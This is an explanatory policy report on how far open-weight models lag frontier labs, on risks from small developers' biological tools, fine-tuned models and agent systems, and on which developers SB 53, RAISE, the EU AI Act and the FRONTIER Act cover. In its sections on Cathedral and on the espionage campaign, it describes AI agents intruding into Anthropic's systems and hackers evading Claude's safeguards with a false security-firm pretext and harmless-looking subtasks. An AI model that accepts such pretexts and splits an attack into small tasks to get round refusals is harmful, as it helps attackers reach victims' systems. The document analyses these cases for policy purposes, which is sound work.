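Kimi K2.5 used a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. It came within two points of GPT-5 on less than a tenth of the compute, though Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-5 as speculative. One way developers reduce compute is the mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026).

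Developers can also improve a model without repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage of training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than two months after GLM-5.2.

A third reason is that knowledge spreads. Once a frontier lab proves that something can be done, rivals work out how. Chinese laboratories publish their methods and weights and build on one another's work. Lambert thinks this makes improvements spread faster there than in Silicon Valley, where engineers trade secrets informally with friends at other firms. A follower also avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments.

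Distillation is the most disputed reason. Leading developers forbid rivals to distil their models. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, they complain of breached terms of service rather than copyright infringement because it is unsettled how copyright law applies to models. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

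Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. Lambert thinks distillation probably accounts for a large part of the catching up, but that it matters less now that models learn more from trial and error on tasks than from imitating a teacher. The compute table can't settle the question either, because if Moonshot had trained on a stronger model's outputs, its total would not include the compute that went into that model, and distillation would look like algorithmic efficiency.

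In late 2026, the United States tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases for lack of chips. Because the two restrictions arrived together, even a clear widening of the lag would not show how much each had contributed. Raschka's figure of 93 days suggests that Moonshot's lag had not grown by early December, but a model released in October, before the new rules, could hardly reflect their effects.

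### How far the measurements can be trusted

Developers can train for a public benchmark, by accident or on purpose, and followers seem to do so more than leaders. This is probably why *How far behind are open models* finds a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too short for the same reason. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

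The lag measured on private questions may in turn be too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret use outside companies to host Chinese models, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. Some closed developers have also had more contact with the supposedly private questions, which would raise their scores.

On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points on 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla. In November the gap was 18 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis moved most of the index to tests with private questions or answers, and Anthropic released stronger models. The published scores do not show how much of the 15-point increase comes from the new tests and how much from the new models.

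Leaders also have models they have not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. Published lags are measured from release, so a frontier lab can have an ability for four to seven months before the measured lag begins.

The other weakness is the use of open-weight models to represent small companies, because the measured lags are mostly those of well-funded followers. Alibaba, one of the largest companies in China, makes the Qwen models and financially backs Moonshot, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all receive Chinese state support, including from a fund of about $8 billion. OpenAI and Amazon have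 also published open-weight models, while Alibaba does not release the weights of some of its strongest models. A company too small to train an open-weight model could still download one on the day of its release.

Size does not predict the lag well even among the followers, since Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind than Moonshot's model.

### From one laboratory to several

The published lags measure the time until the first follower catches up, but how soon several do also matters for oversight. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it was the leading model, with an ECI of 150 on the May 2026 scale. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max both passed it on 20 April. Three companies reached GPT-5's level within two weeks of one another, about eight months after OpenAI. Under Epoch AI's looser rule, the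 first would have caught up earlier, because Kimi K2.5 was already within the margin of error in January.

Cyber ability spread at a similar pace. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched it five months later, and GLM-5.2 had passed it after seven. If the next dangerous ability follows the same pattern, the first follower will have it four to seven months after a leading lab releases it, and two or three companies will have it by about the eighth month. AISI describes this interval as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix weaknesses. The pattern may not hold, because a follower may choose not to build the ability. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

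Delayed releases and hardware requirements lengthen the interval. RedMonk found that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. The strongest open models need expensive hardware. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips, and the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A criminal group could rent such hardware, but an individual with a home computer would have to wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer machines match the leading models from a year or less earlier.

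A company that builds on a rented frontier model does not lag behind the leaders, but the lab that owns the model can cut off the company's access.

An ability can also remain dangerous after the leading labs have moved past it. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. At the time, it was six to seven months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's own cyber index.

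## Can a small specialist developer pose a large risk?

The measured lags of four to ten months apply to companies that train general models. A small firm can gain a strong ability without training a general model. It can train a narrow model on specialist data, adapt an open-weight model from a larger company, or write software around a frontier model that it rents. In the first two cases, the firm alone decides who may use the result. In the third, the frontier lab can also prevent misuse by refusing requests or closing the firm's account.

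### Narrow models trained on special data

Most of the evidence on narrow models comes from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules of 20 kinds, so scientists can write it as a string of letters. To make a protein language model, developers take millions of these strings, hide some of the letters and train the model to fill them in. Evolution has removed most proteins that do not work, so a model that fills the gaps well has learned much about which changes leave a protein working, and it can propose new proteins. Specialised protein models instead predict a single property. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. DeepMind trained it on about 200,000 structures that scientists had measured over decades.

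Biological AI models need little compute compared with chatbots. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, reported in 2024 that training its largest protein language model, ESM3, took about 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4. The top protein language models in turn use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised models, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, at 10^23 operations.

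Compute also seems to matter less for biological models than for general ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* charts a steep rise in biological models' training compute from 2017 to 2021 and slower growth afterwards. According to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, experts suspect that a lack of data limits these models more than a lack of chips. If they are right, a small firm or university group with good data can compete with much richer developers.

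The shortage of data also limits the danger. Databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few records connect a sequence with measurements of what the virus does, so a model has little data from which to learn that connection. It is less clear whether leaving out data on dangerous organisms makes a model safer, because all living things share ancestors and a model may learn from harmless species much of what it would have learned from harmful ones.

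Nobody has a complete list of biological models, but Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196. Epoch AI used a language model to screen scientific papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and to extract details such as each model's size, safeguards and accessibility. Its staff then checked 72 "notable" models by hand. A model could count as notable because other scientists cited it often, a leading journal published it or a prominent group made it, and these criteria don't measure how dangerous it is. The accuracy of the other 1,124 entries depends on how well the language model extracted details from the papers.

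RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed danger directly in their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. From more than 1,000 tools, they assessed several dozen of the most advanced. The index scores each tool on its abilities that could help misuse, its maturity and its availability, according to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the index put 23% of the highest-performing tools in the group with high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source.

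The second percentage represents only eight of 13 tools, so it is less precise than it looks. Availability is also part of the score, which may push open tools toward a high rating and explain some of the link between openness and danger. The index does not name the tools it assessed. A public list would help people with bad intentions find dangerous tools, but without one outsiders cannot check the ratings. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a follow-up project.

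The same safety report found that only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11, had any safeguards, such as leaving out dangerous data or vetting users. Epoch AI publishes the rest of its biology data and updates it daily, but shares the data on safeguards only on request, according to its *Biology AI Models Documentation*. Many biological tools could do little harm even in the wrong hands, so the handful that are both highly rated and open are a much better reason for concern than the 3% figure. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes that developers sort their tools by risk, offer several levels of access and verify that users are legitimate. This would help with future tools but not with those that anyone can already download.

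### Whether general models have overtaken specialist tools

Some researchers think the well-known general models are now the larger biological risk. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, has compiled more than three years of biology test results for models from nine companies and finds that frontier models now outscore human experts. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from a set of examples that general models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. If these researchers are right, much of the danger lies with the companies that regulators and journalists already watch most closely.

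SecureBio, however, compares models with human experts, not with specialist tools. A model can beat a virologist at answering questions about laboratory work and still be worse than a narrow model at designing a protein. Protein design tools kept improving in the spring of 2026, according to NTI, which calls progress across biological tools steady and incremental. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) treats these tools as a different kind of threat from language models.

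The evidence therefore suggests that general models help attackers more with know-how, and specialist tools help them more with design. Which kind of help matters more depends on what is stopping the attacker. In the past it was mostly a lack of expertise, so general models are the more pressing concern when the attacker is unskilled. A skilled group would gain more from better design tools.

A general model that can operate software could also run a specialist tool for someone who would not know how to use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several of the leading labs, discusses this combination in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Responsibility is hard to assign here because the small developer of an open tool does not know who runs it, and the frontier lab sees the requests but may not recognise the purpose of the whole project.

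### Adapting an open-weight model

A firm that takes the second route downloads a general model and fine-tunes it on examples of the work it wants done. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which needs far fewer chips. The adapted model keeps most of the original's general ability and becomes better at the specialist task.

In 2025 researchers at Google and Yale further trained Gemma, Google's open-weight model, on data about gene activity in individual cells. The adapted model generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which the Frontier Model Forum presents as a promising lead for new therapies. Google is a large firm, but anyone can download Gemma and follow the same steps.

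How much a specialist can gain depends on its data and skill. An outside firm without Z.ai's engineers and knowledge of the base model should expect smaller gains than Z.ai made with GLM-5.3. But a security company with a large private collection of software flaws might have better examples to train on than Z.ai did. Biological models can be specialized in the same way. Many are open-weight and scientists commonly fine-tune them, so a small group can take another group's narrow model and specialize it further.

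The risk from a small firm adapting another developer's model is limited, because the firm starts from a model some months behind the leaders and has to pay for the hardware to run it. Within those limits, the firm has complete control over the model. It may also weaken the safeguards unintentionally, since fine-tuning for one task can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in other areas. The original developer may never learn that the adapted model exists. Most of the evidence concerns what is technically possible, and there is little on how often small companies have produced something dangerous.

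### Agent systems built on rented models

An agent system is software that gives a model a goal, carries out each step the model proposes, such as running a program or searching a database, and returns the result so the model can choose the next step. It also keeps notes, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and it may run many copies of the model in parallel. A small firm can write this software and pay a frontier lab for each request to the model. When the lab releases a stronger model, the firm can switch to it and have a stronger system the same day.

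Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a physics start-up, used such a system in the autumn of 2026 to settle a well-known problem in quantum computing. In *Physical Superintelligence*, a co-founder describes physics as the science that holds back all the others. For now the company earns money by making data centres more efficient, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

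The problem was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns a polynomial of degree d in many yes-or-no variables whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is roughly how much the polynomial's value tends to change when that variable flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial's variance is constant, at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), so the largest influence cannot shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/d (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

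Such polynomials describe the answers of a quantum computer, and d grows with the number of times the computer reads its input. If some variable always has a fair amount of influence, an ordinary computer can look for the influential variables and read those. So for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Speed-ups of that size need some structure in the input, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026).

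David Turturean, a recent MIT graduate, built PSI's system. It ran on the company's own infrastructure and used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The system found a full proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). PSI then had the system improve the result twice. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two independent versions of the checker accepted the Lean proof. Turturean reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and called it a huge result. Aaronson also accepts it, though he says he does not fully understand it.

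The mathematical proof is harmless, but it shows how far a small firm can get with someone else's model. How much the firm itself added is unclear. Matt Pines, PSI's chief executive, attributes the system's success to memory and simulation tools that let it consider many possibilities. To measure how much the tools helped, someone would have to give the same model the same problem without them.

PSI also had the model only because Anthropic chose to give it early access, and PSI held back the result until the model was close to release. *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that PSI did not name the model at first and that Anthropic did not answer a request for comment. The TechCrunch report identified the model as Claude Fable 5.2.

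Pines points out that results in physics, unlike those in mathematics, need experiments to confirm them. The same is true of biology, where someone has to make and test whatever a model designs. But a computer can check a proof at once, and an attacker can quickly test whether a software flaw can be exploited. Small firms with agent systems are therefore likely to reach dangerous results sooner in computer security than in the laboratory sciences.

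### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Cathedral is a security start-up whose founders worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's former cost-cutting office. It was a few months old when it reported in October 2026 that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days to break in and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software. Cathedral and Anthropic agree on these points but dispute the rest, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the original Washington Post story.

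| Point | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 12 hours of work by agents | Days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners |
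| Conduct | It kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice | It broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity |
| Significance | A warning for every American company | Cathedral overstated the consequences for national security |

Anthropic adds that the agents did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and it shut off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic also informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

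Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public hours before the news came out. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, has read Cathedral's findings and calls them serious. He thinks Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

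Other specialists blame basic carelessness with outside software rather than a sophisticated AI attack, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. They are probably right about the cause, but this is not very reassuring, because most companies have similar weaknesses and agents make them easier to search for. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* cautions that the published details do not show how much the agents did without human help.

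Cathedral is a young company with a small staff, but it has raised $160 million and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Its total funding would still cover little more than a day of the compute spending OpenAI planned for 2026. For this kind of risk, a company's compute budget is a poor measure of what it can do.

### Whether the provider can cut off access

The best argument that small firms on the third route pose a limited risk is that the provider has control over its customers. The PSI case supports this, since Anthropic decided when the start-up could use the model. Cathedral is a weaker test because the press accounts do not say which model its agents used. Anthropic closed off Cathedral's access as the owner of the systems under attack. If the agents ran on a competitor's model or an open-weight one, Anthropic could not have switched them off.

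In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a large espionage campaign, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. China's embassy in Washington called this speculation. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. By then, a few of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic also said that groups with less experience and money could now potentially mount attacks on this scale (Smith, 2025, in Fortune).

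The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. A provider cannot easily refuse such requests, because real security firms send very similar ones. Cathedral's agents did what a criminal's agents would have done, and the intrusion was legitimate only because Cathedral belonged to the bounty programme. Vetting customers in advance, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, gives a provider better information than the requests alone, but an approved customer can still exceed its permission.

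Cutting off access also works only while the customer has no other model to use. An agent system consists mostly of ordinary software, and its owner can connect it to a different model with modest changes. If every frontier lab refused to serve a security start-up, the start-up could switch to an open-weight model with the cyber ability that the leading models had four to seven months earlier, and no provider could then close its account.

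## Which developers do the safety laws cover?

Safety laws place duties on only some developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the severe risks of general-purpose models, and a federal bill is before the US House of Representatives. The Californian and European laws and the federal bill use training compute to determine which models they cover. California's law and the federal bill then sort the developers of those models by their finances.

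The compute threshold is 10^26 operations in California and in the federal bill, and 10^25 in the European Union. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at full speed would reach 10^25 in a little over a day and 10^26 in about twelve days. Real training runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the state bills with the EU's law and companies' voluntary plans. It finds that governments are converging on the broad outline but disagree on definitions and scope, and it warns that such details have held up legislation before. Definitions and scope also determine whether a given company has any duties.

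### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its coverage depends on a chain of definitions, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the enacted text:

- A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning.
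- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much compute itself.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a large corporation cannot avoid it by putting its laboratory into a small subsidiary. A minority investor is not normally an affiliate, because it does not control the developer.

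Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. It does not have to include safety test results. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish employees who assess such risks when those employees report a serious danger.

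The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that an ability is dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased model weights. The developer must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise its risk assessments and outside testers' role in them.

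Large frontier developers also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover part of the period before release, when a laboratory may already have an ability that nobody outside can test. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can penalise it for breaking that plan. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

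The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a hospital in which a criminal directed the model step by step would therefore fall outside the definition, however many patients were harmed.

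The reporting duty has a similar limit. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer does not have to report a theft that causes neither.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, according to the clause reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law without facing that penalty. Its employees could still sue it for retaliation, because the whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer.

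### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53, including a focus on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It has a stricter reporting deadline than SB 53, requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

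Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent audits of developers' compliance, starting in 2028, according to *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. This goes further than California, where large developers must describe their use of outside testers but need not hire an auditor. Tam adds that Connecticut has passed narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

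California's law has been in force longer than the other state laws, so other governments can learn from how it works in practice. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that can spread across the EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The count includes compute used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention. A developer that uses a large model to produce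 training examples for a smaller one may therefore cross the European threshold even if the smaller model's main training run falls below it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a wide reach if at least 10,000 business users in the EU have access to the model. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives officials a comparable power to cover an individual model below the compute threshold.

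The Act sets two levels of duty for developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. All must document their models, give information to downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

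The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the thresholds for these duties. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the firm cannot find that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

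The Act provides for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply but does not exempt them. The EU usually defines such a company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An AI start-up can meet this definition while renting a great deal of compute, because rented chips do not appear on its balance sheet in the way purchased ones do.

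The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, although developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

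The federal bill, H.R. 9925, has not become law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill began as part of a 269-page draft later split into 11 bills. The tiers in the bill's text depend on compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena writes that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do.

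The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 but has three tiers instead of two. A company moves into a higher tier when its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates, both exceed set amounts. AI spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. The duties in the table follow the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

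| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report on each new model, including risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
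| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The verification organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains no such test. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

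The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days provisionally, or for 90 days after a full finding, and could renew the 90-day order. This power would apply to every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million per day, compared with up to $1 million per day for breaking the bill's other duties.

The bill also defines harm more widely than SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk adds help with a cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. A human-directed attack on a hospital could therefore count if enough patients were seriously injured. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident, even if nobody was harmed.

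The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws it had in mind. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would let stronger state laws stand. The rewritten bill's full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

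Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead alone. They cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and its tiers may change then.

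### Five firms under three sets of rules

The five firms below are invented. All offer their models in California and the EU. Their revenue and AI spending are totals for the previous 36 months, and Firm A earned more than $500 million of its revenue in the last calendar year. Paragraph references in the SB 53 column are to section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, and those in the FRONTIER column are to section 2 of that bill.

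| Firm | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lab with a 3 × 10^26 model, $10 billion revenue and $15 billion AI spending | Large frontier developer: revenue above $500 million, (j) | Very large frontier developer: passes both sums, (22) | Systemic risk presumed: above 10^25, Article 51(2) |
| B. Start-up with a 2 × 10^26 model, $20 million revenue and $2 billion AI spending | Frontier developer, (h), but not a large one: revenue too low, (j) | Frontier developer, (11), but not a large one: spending high enough, revenue too low, (15) | Systemic risk presumed: above 10^25, Article 51(2) |
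| C. Open-weight follower with a 5 × 10^25 model | No duties: below 10^26, (i) | No duties: below 10^26, (12) | Systemic risk presumed: above 10^25, Article 51(2); no open-source exemption, Article 53(2) |
| D. Biology company with a 10^24 model | No duties: below 10^26, (i), and probably not a foundation model, (f) | No duties: below 10^26, (12), and probably not a foundation model, (9) | Probably no duties: does not generate language, images or video, 2025 guidelines |
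| E. Large retailer that adapts an open 2 × 10^26 model with 10^24 operations of its own | No duties: its own compute is too small, (h) | Probably no duties: its own compute is too small, (11) | No duties as a model provider: used less than a third of the original compute, 2025 guidelines |

Only firm A is in the top tier everywhere. In California it must publish and follow a safety framework, in the EU it must test its models and reduce their risks, and under the federal bill it would also have to pay for ongoing outside assessment. One violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its three-year revenue. Under the federal bill, one violation lasting a year could cost it $365 million.

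The start-up, firm B, trained its model with twice the compute needed for SB 53 to apply, but it has to publish only the basic transparency report. The EU gives it the same duties as firm A, apart from any simpler procedures for small companies. Its maximum European fine would be €15 million, most of what it earned in three years, because 3% of its turnover is a smaller sum.

Firm B's tier under the federal bill depends on how quickly its sales grow. If it earned $20 million a year instead of $20 million over three years, its 36-month revenue would be $60 million, and it would be a large frontier developer that needs a safety framework and an annual audit. Both sums are recalculated on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier within weeks. It would then have at least 90 days to publish a framework. Under California's SB 53, a company's revenue in one calendar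 year decides its tier for the next, so firm B would stay in the lower tier until a full year's revenue passed $500 million.

The laws differ most in how they treat firm C, the open-weight follower. It has no duties under SB 53 or the federal bill, but it has all the systemic-risk duties in the EU. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Some well-known followers have used much less compute than firm C, and by Epoch AI's estimates DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 are below the European threshold too. Such models would have the systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designated them.

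Firm D, the biology company, would probably have no duties even if it used a hundred times as much compute. SB 53 and the federal bill cover only foundation models, which must be general in output and adaptable to many tasks, and a model trained to design proteins is neither. The Commission's criteria for designation mention biological sequences, but it can designate only general-purpose models, so a narrow protein model would be hard to designate. The revoked 2023 executive order had a lower threshold for biological models and would have covered firm D.

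Firm E's adapted model counts as a frontier model in California because the law adds the retailer's compute to the original developer's. Firm E still isn't a frontier developer, since SB 53 requires the company itself to have used more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times what firm E used. The federal bill is less clear. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but does not explicitly require the entity to have used all of that power itself. On the most natural reading, firm E is outside the bill, but a court or regulator might disagree. Even if the bill did cover firm E, the firm's high revenue would not put it in a higher tier unless it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI.

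In the EU, firm E would have to use about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original's compute, to become the provider of a new model. If it did not know the original's compute, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24 operations, still more than three times firm E's own total. A retailer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning would be a systemic-risk provider in the EU but would have no duties under SB 53.

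The company that trained the model Firm E fine-tuned would still have had to meet its own duties when it published the weights, because SB 53 treats making a model available for others to modify as a release. But SB 53 requires no one to report on the retailer's changes, even if they weakened the model's safeguards.

### Who can move the thresholds

California's Legislature gave smaller developers lighter duties or none, and explained why in SB 53. It found that the state should track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". For now, SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

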